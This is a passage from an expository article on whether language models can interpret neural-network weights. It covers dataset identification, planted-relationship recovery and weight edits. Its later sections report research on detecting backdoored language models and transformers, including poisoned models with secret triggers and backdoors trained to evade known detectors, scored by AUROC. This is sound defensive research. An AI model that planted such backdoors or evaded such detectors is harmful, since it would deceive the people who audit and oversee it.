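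Opus was much better at deductions that didn't depend on names. For a dataset of Japanese characters, it correctly concluded that the images were grey, although the prompt described them as colour. When the red, green and blue inputs are always identical, training changes their weights by identical amounts, so the differences between them stay as they were at the start. The software's usual starting weights lie between −1/√27 and 1/√27, so two of them can differ by at most about 0.385. No difference in the network exceeded this limit. This evidence isn't conclusive, because two networks trained on colour photographs of fast food also stayed just below the limit. Opus then wrongly identified the dataset as MNIST, the best-known dataset of grey characters, which contains handwritten digits.

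Opus also looked closely at only part of each network, reporting that it read the first and last layers carefully and sampled the middle. In a network that distinguishes cats from dogs, it examined ten of the 78 final hidden units, found the strongest evidence in the top rows of the image, and interpreted this as "heads and ears". Across all 78 units, the evidence was strongest in the second of four rows, so the sample had exaggerated a pattern that happened to fit the label.

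These results come mostly from single runs of one model, and Ahmed moved the labels only once. In that run, he asked Opus to name a well-known dataset if the network resembled one, which may have encouraged the mistake. Opus also had no tools, and 125,000 weights are hard to follow by hand in one reply, so a model with Python might do better. Ahmed didn't test Astra. Still, one clear failure shows that a correct list of class names doesn't prove that the reader got the names from the weights.

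### Does the reader need the weights?

Both Breakout and CIFAR-10 are famous, so memory could always help. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, largely removed this help. They simulated groups of 20,000 patients with bleeding around the brain and trained networks to predict who would die within a month. Besides ordinary medical facts, each patient had ten meaningless laboratory values, l₁ to l₁₀, on a scale from 0 to 10. In some groups the risk rose once l₃ passed 6, by

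0.9 × max(l₃ − 6, 0)

on the log-odds scale. In others it rose only when l₅ and l₈ were both high. In control groups the laboratory values had no effect. No medical knowledge could tell a reader which of these a network had learned.

Astra had to write a simple formula that reproduced the network. Liu and Yang counted a planted relationship as found if the formula gave it the right direction and at least half the right strength. Without tools, Astra found the planted relationship in all 12 runs on networks of 353 weights. At 3,457 weights, it found the threshold in all three runs but the interaction between two values in only one.

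Astra failed on the larger networks because it couldn't do enough arithmetic. It said in its replies that it had fallen back on a linear approximation around an average patient. It calculated the slopes correctly, but a linear formula can't represent an effect that appears only when two values are both high.

With a tool that could run calculations, Astra found the planted relationship in all 39 runs, on networks with up to 38,401 weights. It reported no false relationship of the planted kind in 21 runs on control networks. In some of these runs the tool contained the weights, and in others it only returned the network's predictions. Astra did equally well without the weights, finding the relationship in all 12 such runs and reporting no false one in six control runs.

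*Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (2026) lets a language model write analysis programs and run each network up to 50 times. A model that succeeds under such rules may have learned what the network does by experimenting on it, with little help from the weights.

The weights may still be useful for interpretation. Liu and Yang asked what the networks compute from their inputs, and predictions are enough to answer that. But predictions can't show what a hidden unit represents, since networks with very different hidden units can give the same predictions. In one test, Liu and Yang reordered the hidden units of two small networks and flipped the signs of half the units, which changed every weight but not the outputs. Astra, without tools, still found the same relationships at almost the same strengths. Its answer therefore described what the networks do,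 regardless of how the weights were arranged, but it didn't describe any particular unit.

Experimenting also works best when a network has few inputs and its outputs change smoothly. These networks had 20 inputs or fewer. A language model that misbehaves only after one secret phrase could pass millions of ordinary tests.

### Editing as a test of the reading

A successful edit is an intervention, so it can test a reading of the weights in a way that naming a game can't. The best example in which Astra had no tools is the car in Takehi and colleagues' third task. The network had to back the car up before jumping an obstacle, and it failed in all 256 attempts. Astra saw the weights and one recorded failure, then changed 3.5% of the weights, and the car succeeded in all 1,024 test attempts. Astra must have understood enough about how the inputs affect the controls to change them usefully. But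 this was one edit on one task, and a change to thousands of weights could also work by overriding the old behaviour, even if Astra didn't know what the hidden units had been doing.

The best-known edit, to the language model Qwen3.5-0.8B, depended on running the model. Astra found that the model often got stuck repeating itself, traced this to one direction that two layers write, and removed that direction from 131,072 weights. The share of answers that reached the length limit fell from 93% to 33%, which supports the diagnosis. Gemma 3 270M, which rarely gets stuck, hardly improved (from 6.8% to 7.7% at most). Goedecke points out that Astra located the problem as a competent researcher would, by comparing texts with and without loops.

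Small, precise changes have proved harder. Liu and Yang trained one network on records that missed many deaths among women farmers over 65. With the calculation tool, Astra found this group in all six runs, including three in which it did not have the weights. They then told Astra which group it was and asked it to raise the group's predicted log-odds by 1.6 without changing anyone else's. With the tool, Astra raised them by 1.48 to 1.49, but shifted the other patients' by 0.20 to 0.21 on average. A script by Liu and Yang did slightly better in a fifth of a second, raising the group's log-odds by 1.51 and shifting the other patients' by 0.13 on average.

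*WeightBench* (2026), a set of tests for reading, fixing and writing networks, reaches a similar conclusion under strict limits on compute and on how much a model may be changed. Language models could write working control networks from scratch, but they were too imprecise to repair a fault or compress a large language model without serious damage elsewhere. This fits the difference between written and trained networks, since the writer of a new network can give each unit one job, but repairing a trained network requires knowing everything else that a weight does.

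### Looking for hidden backdoors

Backdoors are the strongest practical reason to read weights. A backdoor makes a model behave badly only when its input contains a secret trigger, so running the model on ordinary inputs won't reveal it. Goworek and colleagues gave Astra the weights of two language models with 190 million parameters each and asked which one was poisoned. The poisoned model produced gibberish whenever its input contained a certain keyword. Astra could open the files but couldn't run code.

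When the poison had been mixed in throughout training, Astra chose correctly in 10 of 10 runs. When it came from extra training at the end, Astra chose correctly in 7 of 10, and random guessing would do at least that well 17% of the time. In a harder test with pairs of small add-ons that gave a model a personality, Astra picked the malicious one in 23 of 32 cases. If the cases were independent, random guessing would do at least that well about 1% of the time.

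Astra never found the trigger or described the bad behaviour. In the first test, it mistook some rarely used tokens that had been trained in only one of the models for the trigger. They probably came from the gibberish. In the second, it usually concluded, wrongly, that the model had learned to stop writing early. So it could pick the right model for the wrong reason, and an auditor who acted on its explanation would look for the wrong fault. It also always had a clean model for comparison, which an auditor may not have.

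A month before Takehi and colleagues' post, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Weight Oracles*, had tried fine-tuning a language model with three billion parameters to read very small transformers of about 2,000 weights each. As a first step, the model had to predict a transformer's output from its weights.

One early attempt stuck at 45% accuracy for a revealing reason. The model was supposed to apply an MLP block, which adds its result to its input, h:

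output = h + MLP(h)

A classifier that uses h alone and ignores the block's weights is right 45.1% of the time. The language model had learned this shortcut and wasn't processing the weights. Kabra and colleagues then split the task so that the model did only the multiplications by weights, in five separate steps, and ordinary code did everything in between. Accuracy on new transformers rose to 99%.

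For the second step, Kabra and colleagues trained a model to answer fixed questions such as "Does this model have dead neurons?" The training examples included transformers with harmless faults, such as noisy or oversized weights, but none with backdoors. The researchers knew the right answers because they had created each fault themselves, and the answers used a fixed vocabulary. These constraints leave the reader much less freedom to choose a label that merely sounds right.

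They then used 13 of the questions to look for backdoors, and scored the results by AUROC, the probability that a transformer with a backdoor looks more suspicious than a clean one. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Over a mixture of four kinds of backdoor, the oracle scored 0.81. This is how it compared with a hand-made measure of unusual strength in the attention weights:

| Kind of backdoor | Weight Oracle | Hand-made measure |
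|---|---|---|
| Trigger in the first position | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| The same, trained to evade known detectors | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Trigger in the last position | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| Weak backdoor that often fails | 0.77 | 0.45 |

In a separate test on the first kind alone, the oracle averaged 0.93 over five runs. It is more dependable than the hand-made measure when the attacker's method is unknown. However, one of the harmless faults was fairly close to a backdoor, because it made a single token push the answer towards one class.

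False alarms would be a serious problem in practice. A setting that catches 94% of the first kind of backdoor also flags 20% of clean transformers. If one transformer in 100 had a backdoor, only about one in 22 of those flagged would have one. The oracle also doesn't receive the token embeddings, so it can't name the trigger.

Kabra and colleagues also tried starting the oracle from the model that had learned to simulate transformers. This raised the score for the first kind of backdoor from 0.89 to 0.97 but lowered it for the other three, so the overall score fell from 0.81 to 0.73. Spotting unusual-looking weights and working out what weights compute therefore seem to be partly separate skills, even in networks this small.
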